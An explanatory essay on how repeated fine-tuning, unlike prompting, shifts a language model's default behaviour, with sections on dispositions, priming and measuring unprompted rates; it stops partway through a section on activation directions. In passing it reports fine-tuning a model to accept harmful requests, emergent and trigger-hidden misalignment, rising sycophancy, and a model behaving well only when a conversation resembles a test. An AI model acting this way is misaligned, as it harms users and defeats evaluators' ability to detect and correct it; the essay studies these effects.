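# How repeated fine-tuning changes the default behaviour of AI models

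## Fine-tuning, prompts and default behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already gone through a first, much larger round of training. Developers use it to give a model a skill, a tone of voice or a character, and the change stays in the model afterwards. A prompt, the text that a person or a program gives the model, can bring out many of the same behaviours, but only while it is present. A chatbot may therefore talk like a sailor because something in the conversation calls for it, or because training has made sailor talk likely in any conversation. The two causes can produce the same sentence, but only the trained behaviour is likely to continue when the prompt is removed and another user asks about something unrelated, such as train times. Most of the experiments that separate the two causes date from 2025 and 2026, and many use small open-weight models,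 whose developers have published the weights for anyone to run.

### Weights and context

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program generates a whole answer by repeatedly picking a word at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. Once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most likely next word, at 0.77. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be words or parts of words.) Because each pick is random, the same question can get different answers, so a language model shows a given behaviour at a certain rate.

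Those probabilities depend on the weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, inside the network, and on the context, which is all the text the model is given at that moment. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model, so a prompt changes only the context. Because training changes the weights, it changes the probabilities for every context, including contexts that nobody considered when choosing the training examples.

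A model that is given two or three worked examples in its prompt will often carry out a task it would otherwise have got wrong. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights don't change. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picked up is lost when the conversation ends, and the next conversation starts from the same place.

### How training changes the weights

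Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model predicts each next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The later steps that turn it into a usable assistant are called post-training.

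Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from examples. Each one pairs an input x, usually a question or an instruction, with a target answer y. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Written out, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

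where y₁, y₂ and so on are the successive words of the answer. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised that probability to 0.5, the word adds only 0.7. In practice the sum usually covers the answer alone, and the question serves as context. So does anything else that accompanies every example, such as a system prompt; this fixed accompaniment is the training context. Nothing in the formula settles how the model will behave on questions outside the training set, or when the training context is missing.

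Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the usual alternative, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a weight matrix W becomes W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows hold about 131,000 between them. Together, B and A form an adapter, which an engineer can remove to restore the previous model. While attached, the adapter acts on every prompt, so it counts as a change of weights when distinguishing the effects of training from those of a prompt.

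O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on four companies' datasets using both adapters and full fine-tuning. Adapters achieved a median 98% of the improvement in loss that full fine-tuning did. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with quite different structure, so models that score equally on the trained task may behave differently on other tasks.

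Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without written answers. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or a second model that imitates human preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a closely related method, trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. Thinking Machines estimates that a score provides only about one bit of information per attempt, whereas the information from a supervised example grows with its length. RL can still have a considerable effect on a model's style because it scores text that the model itself produced. A mannerism that happens to accompany high scores can therefore become more common even if nobody wrote it into an example.

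### The system prompt, the chat template and the assistant

When a person types a question into a chat window, the model usually receives a system prompt before the question, in which whoever runs the service sets the model's role and tone. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. A chat template joins the system prompt and the turns of the conversation into one continuous text, with markers that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, from the documentation of a widely used software library, gives an example in which the system prompt specifies a chatbot that talks like a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues it as it would any other text, here with "Matey" and an explanation that helicopters are not food.

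When researchers leave out the system prompt, the context still contains the template's markers, and some templates add a standard system message. Reports of how a model behaves "without a prompt" nearly always describe its response to a question inside this template, with no other system prompt.

In that bare setting, the model answers as a character of sorts, or persona. A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description of a character would capture, such as a sailor, a stern editor or a helpful assistant. Its style can still vary with the situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives the example of someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends while holding the same values throughout. Web text comes from many such speakers, and a model predicts it better if it takes account of who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona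 Selection Model* that base models learn to simulate many personas for this reason, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant.

Even a base model can temporarily play the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant into the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. Without those conversations, the model no longer plays the assistant. Post-training builds the character into the weights, which makes it the default persona, the one a model shows when no system prompt or instruction assigns it another.

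In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put 240 questions to three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, both with no system prompt and with four neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself". They compared the models' internal activity with their activity under 275 assigned roles. The default lay close to one end of the main direction along which the roles differed. In the one model family where they could also examine the base version, nearly the same directions were present before post-training, which fits the view that assistant training selects from what the model already contains. They concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default behaviour.

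### What "repeated" can mean

Training can pass over the same examples several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. If the model's weights change after every example, the number of updates is the number of epochs times the number of examples. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed while training a base model of seven billion parameters on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Training for 128 epochs on 400 examples produced scores 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science tests than training for one epoch on 51,200 examples. O'Neill and colleagues gave nearly the opposite advice for their commercial tasks, because after about two epochs the answers stopped improving and the models got worse at following general instructions. The tasks and starting models differ too much for one result to refute the other. Neither team measured default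 behaviour, and the best number of epochs for a task is a poor guide to how many it takes to instil a habit.

A behaviour can also recur across many different examples, each of which the model sees perhaps once. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used another model to write 1,000 question-and-answer pairs for each target behaviour, such as a preference for owls. Every pair had an empty system message. Because the questions vary while the behaviour stays the same, training is less likely to tie the behaviour to any particular wording.

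Models are also trained in successive rounds. *Olmo 3* (2025) openly documents one such sequence, from pretraining through SFT and preference tuning to RL. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL problems. A habit may be faint after one stage and strong after the next. In the experiments of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate at which Olmo 3 sided sycophantically with its users more than doubled during preference tuning and persisted through RL. The sequence can extend over several generations of models when one model's outputs become training data for another, as with the mentions of goblins that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces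 through the company's releases.

A developer can present a behaviour 6,000 times by using 6,000 different examples once each, 1,000 examples for six epochs, or 1,000 examples for two epochs in each of three stages. The total is the same in each case, but there is no reason to expect the same default behaviour from all three.

### Mentions of the sea

Suppose a model with no persona in its prompt answers 1,000 everyday questions about recipes, spreadsheets and train fares, none of which has to do with ships or coasts. If ten of the answers mention the sea, the unprompted rate of that behaviour is 1%. The unprompted rate is the share of answers that show a behaviour, measured on a fixed set of questions that don't cue it.

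If we now add a line to the system prompt that makes the model an old sailor and ask again, 600 of the 1,000 answers (60%) mention the sea. The sailor line is a cue, meaning anything in the current context that makes a behaviour more likely while it is there. It doesn't change the weights, so deleting it brings the rate back down to 1%.

In the final case, the sailor line is removed and the model is fine-tuned on a large number of answers that mention the sea. When it is asked the same 1,000 questions with no persona, 350 of its answers mention the sea. The earlier 60% rate was the effect of a cue, but this 35% rate reflects a change in the model's default disposition, which is its tendency to show a behaviour across ordinary prompts that neither ask for it nor hint at it.

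The 35% rate is in one respect more serious than the 60% rate, because it affects all users, including those asking for a recipe, while the 60% rate affects only users who meet the sailor prompt. Testing the fine-tuned model only with the sailor prompt would not have shown whether a high rate came from the prompt, the training or both. Fine-tuning can also influence a model more than a prompt does. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, found that fine-tuning was more effective than a system prompt at giving models a conversational tone, even with only 100 training examples.

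In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to accept harmful requests, using training examples with no system prompt. They measured how often the model accepted such requests under different system prompts, before and after fine-tuning.

| System prompt | Accepted before fine-tuning | Accepted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 100.0% |
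| Instruction to refuse harmful requests | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| Instruction to accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100.0% |

In the invented case, the 76.1% corresponds to the sailor prompt and the 100% in the top row corresponds to the sea after fine-tuning. The 26.2% has no counterpart there. An explicit instruction to refuse stopped the fine-tuned model from complying with most requests, but its compliance rate stayed far above the original model's 0%, so a cue can weaken a trained default without removing it.

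Prompted and trained behaviour may differ in manner as well as in frequency, and measuring frequency alone can miss this. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when Qwen-2.5 was told to act paranoid, it interrupted the performance with reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. After fine-tuning, the model answered a plain question with detailed suspicions about a boss and friends, without such interruptions. The comparison is based on a reading of outputs from one family of models.

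Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far removed from the training examples. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, leads to broadly harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations.

The sea example uses round numbers and leaves out most of the difficult questions. Across how many kinds of prompt must a behaviour appear before it counts as a default, and how can anyone measure that without hinting at the behaviour? How long does a cue keep working within a conversation? Do a prompt and a round of fine-tuning change the same quantity inside the model, so that one could offset the other, or different ones? How fast does the unprompted rate rise with repeated training, and does it level off? What else changes along with the trained behaviour? If all the training examples had included the sailor prompt, would the model mention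 the sea only when given that prompt? Once a default has shifted, does later training on other things gradually reverse the shift?

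## What it means for a behaviour to be a default

A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, a property about what a thing would do in certain conditions. A fine-tuned model's tendency to mention the sea is also a disposition, because the model has it even when it is not producing text.

The obvious way to define a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) describes and rejects. On this analysis, something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Similarly, a model mentions the sea by default if it would do so when asked an ordinary question. Most of the difficulties with this analysis apply to glasses as well as models, but one is specific to language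 models. The program picks words at random, so there is often no single answer that the model would give.

### Masks and finks

Suppose someone wraps a fragile glass in packing material and then strikes it, and the glass survives. The glass seems to have been fragile all along, which is presumably why it was packed. Yet it would not break if struck, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it is not fragile. The packing is a mask, meaning that it leaves the disposition unchanged but blocks the process by which the blow would have broken the glass.

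A fink changes the disposition itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the original example, C. B. Martin's "electro-fink", a device attached to a dead electrical wire. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment, so the wire would conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead beforehand. The device can also work in reverse, killing a live wire on contact, much as a circuit-breaker does. A mimicker produces the response in a thing that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined someone who hates the sound styrofoam makes and tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever they hear something strike it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

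A system prompt can suppress a trained habit without removing it. An instruction to refuse harmful requests made Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned model accept far fewer of them, but it didn't change the model's weights, so deleting it would bring the old rate back without further training.

An argument from Lewis supports the view that the habit is still there while the prompt suppresses it. He imagines a sorcerer who resolves to protect one glass from a production line by casting a spell the instant anything strikes it. Until then, the glass is a perfect duplicate of the others. They are fragile, so this one must be fragile too, because things that are alike inside have the same dispositions. Two copies of a file of weights are more exact duplicates than any two glasses. If one copy runs under an instruction never to mention the sea and the other runs without it, the copies differ only in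 their surroundings, so by Lewis's reasoning both have the habit.

The other two counterexamples also have equivalents. The sailor prompt is a mimicker when it is given to a model with no maritime training. A fink would have to change the model's weights at the moment of asking. No prompt does this, but a company could build a fink by detaching a model's adapter whenever a question involved ships.

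Choi and Gundersen, whose replies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, instead hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck. They say it has a different disposition, which is to break when struck *without packing*. Their view preserves the simple analysis but makes a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings. For language models, much of this disagreement depends on what "the model" refers to. Someone who means the weights will side with Lewis, while someone who means the service a customer uses, including its prompt, has reason to side with Choi and Gundersen.

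*Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who accepts that dispositions can have masks and finks should also accept that these can be internal to the object. Further training can produce something very like an internal mask if it teaches a model to drop a habit in some settings but leaves it intact in others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. The behaviour then can't be revealed by deleting an instruction, only by using a different sort of prompt.

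### A definition over a stated set of prompts

The philosophers Manley and Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, define a disposition by what a thing would do across many cases rather than in one. On their account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the fully specified cases in which something strikes it. A few cases in which packing or a sorcerer protects the glass don't matter if it breaks in enough of the others. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. Its weakness is that there are infinitely many cases, and nobody has a good way to say what proportion of them a given group makes up, or which cases should count for more.

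Anyone testing a language model can avoid most of that trouble by writing the cases down. Let w stand for the model's weights, c for a context and B for a behaviour, and let p(B | c, w) be the probability that an answer sampled in that context shows the behaviour. Let C be a stated reference set of contexts, each with a share q(c) of the total, the shares adding up to 1. The contexts in C are ordinary prompts that neither ask for B nor hint at it. The model's default disposition towards B is the pattern of probabilities p(B | c, w) across C, and its average is

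average rate = sum over all c in C of q(c) × p(B | c, w)

The unprompted rate estimates this average from a sample of answers. A complete statement of a default includes the questions, the share of each, and whatever is held constant, such as the chat template, any system message and the sampling settings. It doesn't need a threshold above which a behaviour counts as a default, because one model can be more disposed to mention the sea than another, or than it was before fine-tuning.

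The definition refers to a pattern because an average can hide how behaviour varies between situations. Suppose one model mentions the sea in 35% of its answers whatever the subject, while a second does so in 80% of answers about recipes and 5% of all others. If 40% of the questions in a test are about recipes, both models score 35%. If only 10% are, the second model's score falls to 12.5% and the first's stays at 35%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of existing tests of models' tendencies, which often reduce behaviour to one number that changes with the mix of situations in the test.

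The same pattern of behaviour can have different causes. Lewis defines the causal basis of a glass's fragility as the property that, together with a blow, causes it to break, and he notes that this basis may differ between fragile things. Similarly, two models with quite different arrangements of weights might respond alike to every prompt in C but differently to prompts outside it. The definition also leaves open whether a model plays a character or has one. Berger and Dung (2026) say in *Mask or Mind?* that researchers debating this question apply many different roleplay views inconsistently.

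### Capabilities, single answers and triggers

Most chat models can swear, but hardly any do so unasked. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". A test of capability therefore uses prompts that call for the behaviour as clearly as possible. A test of a default has to leave those prompts out, so a model may score 100% on the capability test and 0% on the default test.

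Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add a mathematical difference. More of a capability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak for the task. They give the example of a model that prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can be quite fond of red and still choose correctly. They write the probability of success as

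P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and A scales the peak to 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1 and the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities. When the tendencies of six model families were pushed in one direction or the other, estimates of those tendencies from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. These tendencies were induced rather than default, but the result suggests that a tendency can be measured and carries over from one task to another.

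A single answer is poor evidence of a default. A model that mentions the sea in 1% of its answers has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred answers, and someone may share that answer online as typical. A model that mentions it in 35% of its answers has about a one in nine chance of not mentioning it in five answers. Larger samples solve this problem, but outputs under the sampled conditions still do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes in an Aristotelian argument about character. For example, a model that behaves well only when a conversation resembles a test will look well behaved if every sampled prompt resembles a test.

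A behaviour tied to a trigger can be as much a product of training as a default is. If fine-tuning has taught a model to mention the sea whenever the sailor prompt is present, and only then, its weights dispose it to mention the sea *when given that prompt*. Mentioning the sea is still not a default, because p(B | c, w) stays low throughout C.

A model's behaviour depends on both its prompt and its weights. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing models' values, scored all 25 combinations of five commercial models and five short persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona prompt explained 79% of the variation in the scores. The underlying model explained the other 21%, which *EigenBench* interprets as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts. This split depends heavily on the choice of prompts, since with five near-identical personas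 the models would have explained almost all the variation.

### Chronic and temporary accessibility

In the 1980s, psychologists studied a similar difference in people. Some people habitually judge others by how kind they are, and will see kindness in an ambiguous act without prompting. Others may see it only because they have just come across the word "generous". Psychologists call a lasting readiness to use a concept chronic accessibility, and a short-lived readiness temporary accessibility. They call the exposure that produces temporary accessibility priming.

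In *Nature of Priming Effects on Categorization*, Higgins, Bargh and Lombardi (1985) compared the effects of recent and frequent priming. They exposed participants to words for two competing traits that could describe the same behaviour, as "independent" and "aloof" can. Words for one trait appeared more often, but the last word was for the other. Participants then read an ambiguous description of a person and characterised that person. When the description came 15 seconds after the last priming word, they tended to use the recent trait. After 120 seconds they tended to use the frequent one, which suggests that the effect of frequent priming lasts longer.

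In *The Additive Nature of Chronic and Temporary Sources of Construct Accessibility*, Bargh, Bond and colleagues (1986) studied lasting and temporary accessibility in one experiment. They recruited people for whom kindness or shyness was a chronically accessible idea, and others for whom it was not. Each person was subliminally shown either no trait-related words or 80 of them, then read an ambiguous description of someone and rated that person. Chronic accessibility and priming each made the ratings more extreme, and their effects were independent and additive. Priming also worked on people who had no chronic tendency. Psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known priming results, so the size of these effects deserves some caution, but the distinction between lasting and temporary accessibility does not depend on their size.

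Fine-tuning resembles the chronic source and a prompt resembles the temporary one, but people and models differ in what they retain. Every word that Higgins and colleagues showed their participants left some trace in them, which is how frequent priming could outlast recent priming after the words had gone. A model with frozen weights keeps no such trace from one conversation to the next. Forty mentions of ships in a prompt may influence the answer more than one mention does, but they don't change the weights as fine-tuning does. Priming fades in a person after the stimulus has disappeared, whereas a cue in a model's context stays there word for word, available at every step of the answer, until the program removes it or the conversation ends, although its influence may weaken as other text accumulates.

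A smaller mismatch is that the psychologists' participants interpreted somebody else's behaviour, whereas the experiments on models mostly measure what the model itself produces.

### Prompts that never go away

A company may put the same system prompt in front of every conversation for a year. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) notes that such prompts include statements of identity, values and communication style, that companies generally keep them private, and that the statements do not always carry through to behaviour. If a prompt makes the model talk like a sailor, every customer sees that behaviour, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the prompt or the training causes it. Under the definition, sailor talk is a default of the service, because every context in the service's reference set contains the prompt, but it may not be a default of the weights. The difference matters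 when the company edits the prompt, which could end the behaviour immediately, or when another firm builds a product on the same weights.

Memory features also make it harder to tell a default from a response to a cue. Suppose a user chats about sailing in March and the service stores a note of it. In June, the service inserts the note into a conversation about tax, and the model brings up boats. The note is acting as a cue, though to this user the model seems to have acquired a habit. The effect closely resembles chronic accessibility, because an old experience is affecting a new answer. But the note doesn't affect other users' answers, and its effect stops if the user deletes it. The March conversation could affect the model's weights only if the company later used it as training data.

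Defaults are harder to identify when a cue appears in most real traffic. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) observes that software asks models for JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, rather than prose, and that this traffic increasingly dwarfs chat traffic. Suppose a model mentions the sea in 50% of its JSON answers and 1% of its chat answers, and 70% of requests ask for JSON. The model then mentions the sea in about 35% of all its answers, but a test made up of chat questions would measure a rate of 1%. Strictly, the request for JSON is a cue, because it makes the behaviour more likely. Yet it has no connection with the sea, and no tester would think to exclude it in advance. It is sensible to report the two rates separately and say that the model mentions the sea by default in JSON. An engineer deciding whether to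 use the model would also want the combined rate of 35%.

### The empty prompt

A bare question inside a chat template is still a context, so removing every instruction does not reveal what the weights do on their own. Such a question resembles the conversations of post-training more than it resembles many other things a model receives. Parikh tested how much this context matters by giving 31 requests to 44 models with no system prompt. Thirty had the form "Name a tree", and the last was "Pick a word". Each request had a chat version, which ended with an instruction to reply with one word, and a JSON version, which replaced that with an instruction to put the answer in a JSON field. None of the requests had a wrong answer, so the change of format gave the models no reason to change their choice.

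The models agreed with one another more when asked to answer in JSON. The share of answers to "Pick a word" that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. In 28 of the 31 categories the most popular answer stayed the same, so the format mostly strengthened preferences that the models already shared. Individual models' favourites were less stable. Parikh identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the popular one, such as gouda for a cheese, and sampled each 20 more times in both formats. The typical favourite appeared in about 90% of chat answers. Asking for JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 of the 144 cases (53%), and in 29% the model switched to the popular choice.

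The format also created favourites that chat had never shown, as with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the colour cerulean.

| Model | Request | Answer | Share in chat | Share in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Name a color | cerulean | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Name an occupation | carpenter | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Name a fruit | mango | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Name a fruit | mango | 100% | 0% |

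XML, another format that models learn to answer in, had much the same overall effect as JSON. YAML and CSV, which models mostly read rather than write, had no reliable effect across the full set of questions, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. Parikh takes this pattern as evidence that the effect comes mainly from post-training for tool use, and partly from the way data files look in pretraining text. Forcing the model to produce valid JSON during generation added almost nothing to the effect of asking for JSON.

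Parikh used only one wording for each format and reached all the models through a single service, which did not apply the requested sampling settings uniformly. One-word choices are also much narrower than tone of voice or character, and a model whose choice of colour depends on the format may have the same manner in every format. Even so, the fruit answers show that a chat-only test can easily mislead. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both answered "mango" all twenty times in chat. In JSON, Fable answered "mango" nineteen times and Terra answered "apple" every time.

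## Measuring how readily a behaviour appears unprompted

A model's answer shows whether a behaviour appeared, such as a mention of the sea, but not how probable it was. A tester has to estimate that probability, either by counting the answers that contain the behaviour or by using a substitute, such as the probability the model gives to one chosen sentence. Most methods work well for behaviours that appear moderately often and are least reliable for those that almost never or almost always appear. Those cases often matter most, because developers want to know whether an unwanted behaviour has gone and whether a wanted one will last.

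### Counting answers

If k of n answers show a behaviour, the estimated unprompted rate is p̂ = k/n. For the fine-tuned model in the sea example, that is 350/1,000, or 35%. Another 1,000 answers would give a slightly different figure, so testers report a 95% confidence interval, a range from a procedure that captures the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

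which here runs from 32% to 38%. The formula fails at the extremes. If no answer shows the behaviour, p̂ is 0 and so is the width of the interval, as though the tester were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

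(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval pulls the estimate slightly towards 50% and always has some width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%.

Suppose a model mentions the sea in none of 300 answers. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the result barely rules out a rate of 1%. Statisticians shorten this calculation to the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n after n trials with no occurrence. The Wilson interval gives a limit of 1.3% because it leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. At a true rate of 1%, a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce 10,000 mentions of the sea. Lowering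 the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no mention. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same rule and warns against concluding from zero recorded events that a drug is harmless. It advises asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

The rule assumes that the 300 answers are independent. If they come from 30 questions asked ten times each, rather than 300 questions asked once, and the model answers each question in much the same way every time, they provide little more information than 30 answers would. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than to 1%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard statistical adjustment for such clusters also gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small tests.

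Repeated answers to one question are still useful, because they show how the behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given prompt produces a behaviour its elicitation probability. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

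1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few prompts that are highly likely to produce a behaviour can account for most of its occurrences. Jones and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated it to predict the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. For Claude models released in 2024 and their base versions, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Searching only for the most effective prompt does not measure how often a behaviour appears. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not give its probability.

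### Rates near 100%

A model that mentions the sea in 99% of its answers and one that does so in 99.9% look alike in any ordinary test. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) where p is the rate, make the difference clearer. A rate of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, and a rate of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9. On this scale, the difference of 2.3 is as large as that between 50% and 91%.

Testers can also use log-odds to measure how firm a default is. They add counter-evidence to the prompt, in the form of plain answers that don't mention the sea, and count how many examples it takes to bring the rate below 50%. If the model starts at log-odds L and each example lowers them by δ, the rate reaches 50% after L/δ examples. The table uses an invented δ of 0.5.

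| True rate | Log-odds | Sea-free answers expected in 300 | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 30 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.3 | 14 |

The same method can also count the examples needed to elicit the behaviour. A model with a rate of 1% would need ten examples of sea talk to pass 50%, whereas the fine-tuned model at 35% would need only two. Researchers can also use an opposing instruction instead of examples. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, only the instruction to refuse brought the fine-tuned model's rate below 100%.

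The count depends on which examples are used, since ten vivid ones may have more effect than twenty dull ones, and it may depend on their order. The formula also assumes that every example has the same effect, which a tester has to check by plotting the log-odds against the number of examples. Because the prompt now contains cues, the result describes how a default responds to them, which is related to but not the same as how often it appears without them.

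Converting a count to log-odds doesn't help when every attempt shows the behaviour. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors, gives the example of 180 failures in 180 attempts. The Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%, which in log-odds is 3.8 to infinity.

### The probability of a chosen answer

With an open-weight model, a tester can skip the sampling and compute the probability of a particular answer. Let y be a target answer that shows the behaviour and y′ an alternative that doesn't. The score for a prompt x is

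log p(y | x) − log p(y′ | x)

Suppose that a model continues "For a holiday, I'd suggest the" with "coast" at a probability of 0.30 and "mountains" at 0.10. Its score is the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, which is log 3, or about 1.1. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.05, the score rises to log 12, or about 2.5. For an answer of several words, the log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, as in the loss used for fine-tuning.

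This measure can pick up changes that counting sampled answers would miss. If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.0001 to 0.001, its logarithm rises by 2.3, but a tester who samples 300 answers before and after training will probably not see that answer either time. The measure also works when the probability is close to 1, for the same reason.

The probability of one specific answer is a limited measure because people usually care about a broader behaviour. A model can mention the sea in thousands of ways, and training may make one of them likelier without making the model mention the sea more often overall. Longer answers also have lower probabilities because they contain more words, so the target and the alternative should be of similar length. Jones and colleagues compared three options. Measuring the probability of a specific answer takes a single run of the model, but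 the result may not reflect how often the behaviour occurs. Measuring the probability of a key word inside that answer takes equally little computation, but the tester has to supply the words before it, which the model might never have written. Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring how often the behaviour occurs, but it takes the most computation.

### Comparison with a control model

Fine-tuning on almost anything changes a model's style. If a model becomes chattier, it may mention the sea more often simply because it mentions everything more often. A control model shows how much of a change comes from fine-tuning as such. It starts from the same weights and goes through the same number of updates, with the same template and similar questions, but its answers have nothing to do with the sea. The effect of the sea training is then

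effect = rate after sea training − rate after neutral training

Suppose the original model mentions the sea in 1% of answers, the control in 4% and the sea-trained model in 35%. Measured against the control, the effect is 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 34 if each model gave 1,000 independent answers. When both models answer the same questions, calculating the difference for each question usually narrows the interval.

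Neutral training accounts for only 3 of the 34 percentage points the rate has gained since the original model, but for 1.4 of the 4.0 gained in log-odds, or about a third. The rate is better for predicting what users will see, and log-odds are better for comparing how far training has shifted models that started at different rates.

The interval accounts for random variation in sampling answers but not in training. A second run on the same data, with the examples in a different order, might produce a rate of 28% or 42%, so a careful comparison needs several runs of each kind. Neutral answers that are all terse and factual may also bias the comparison by training the control to digress about the coast less often, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

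### Directions in a model's activations

Inside the network, each word of a text produces a long list of numbers, the model's activations. To measure a trait there, researchers collect activations from answers that show it and from answers that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v. For new activations h, the projection is

score = (h · v) / |v|

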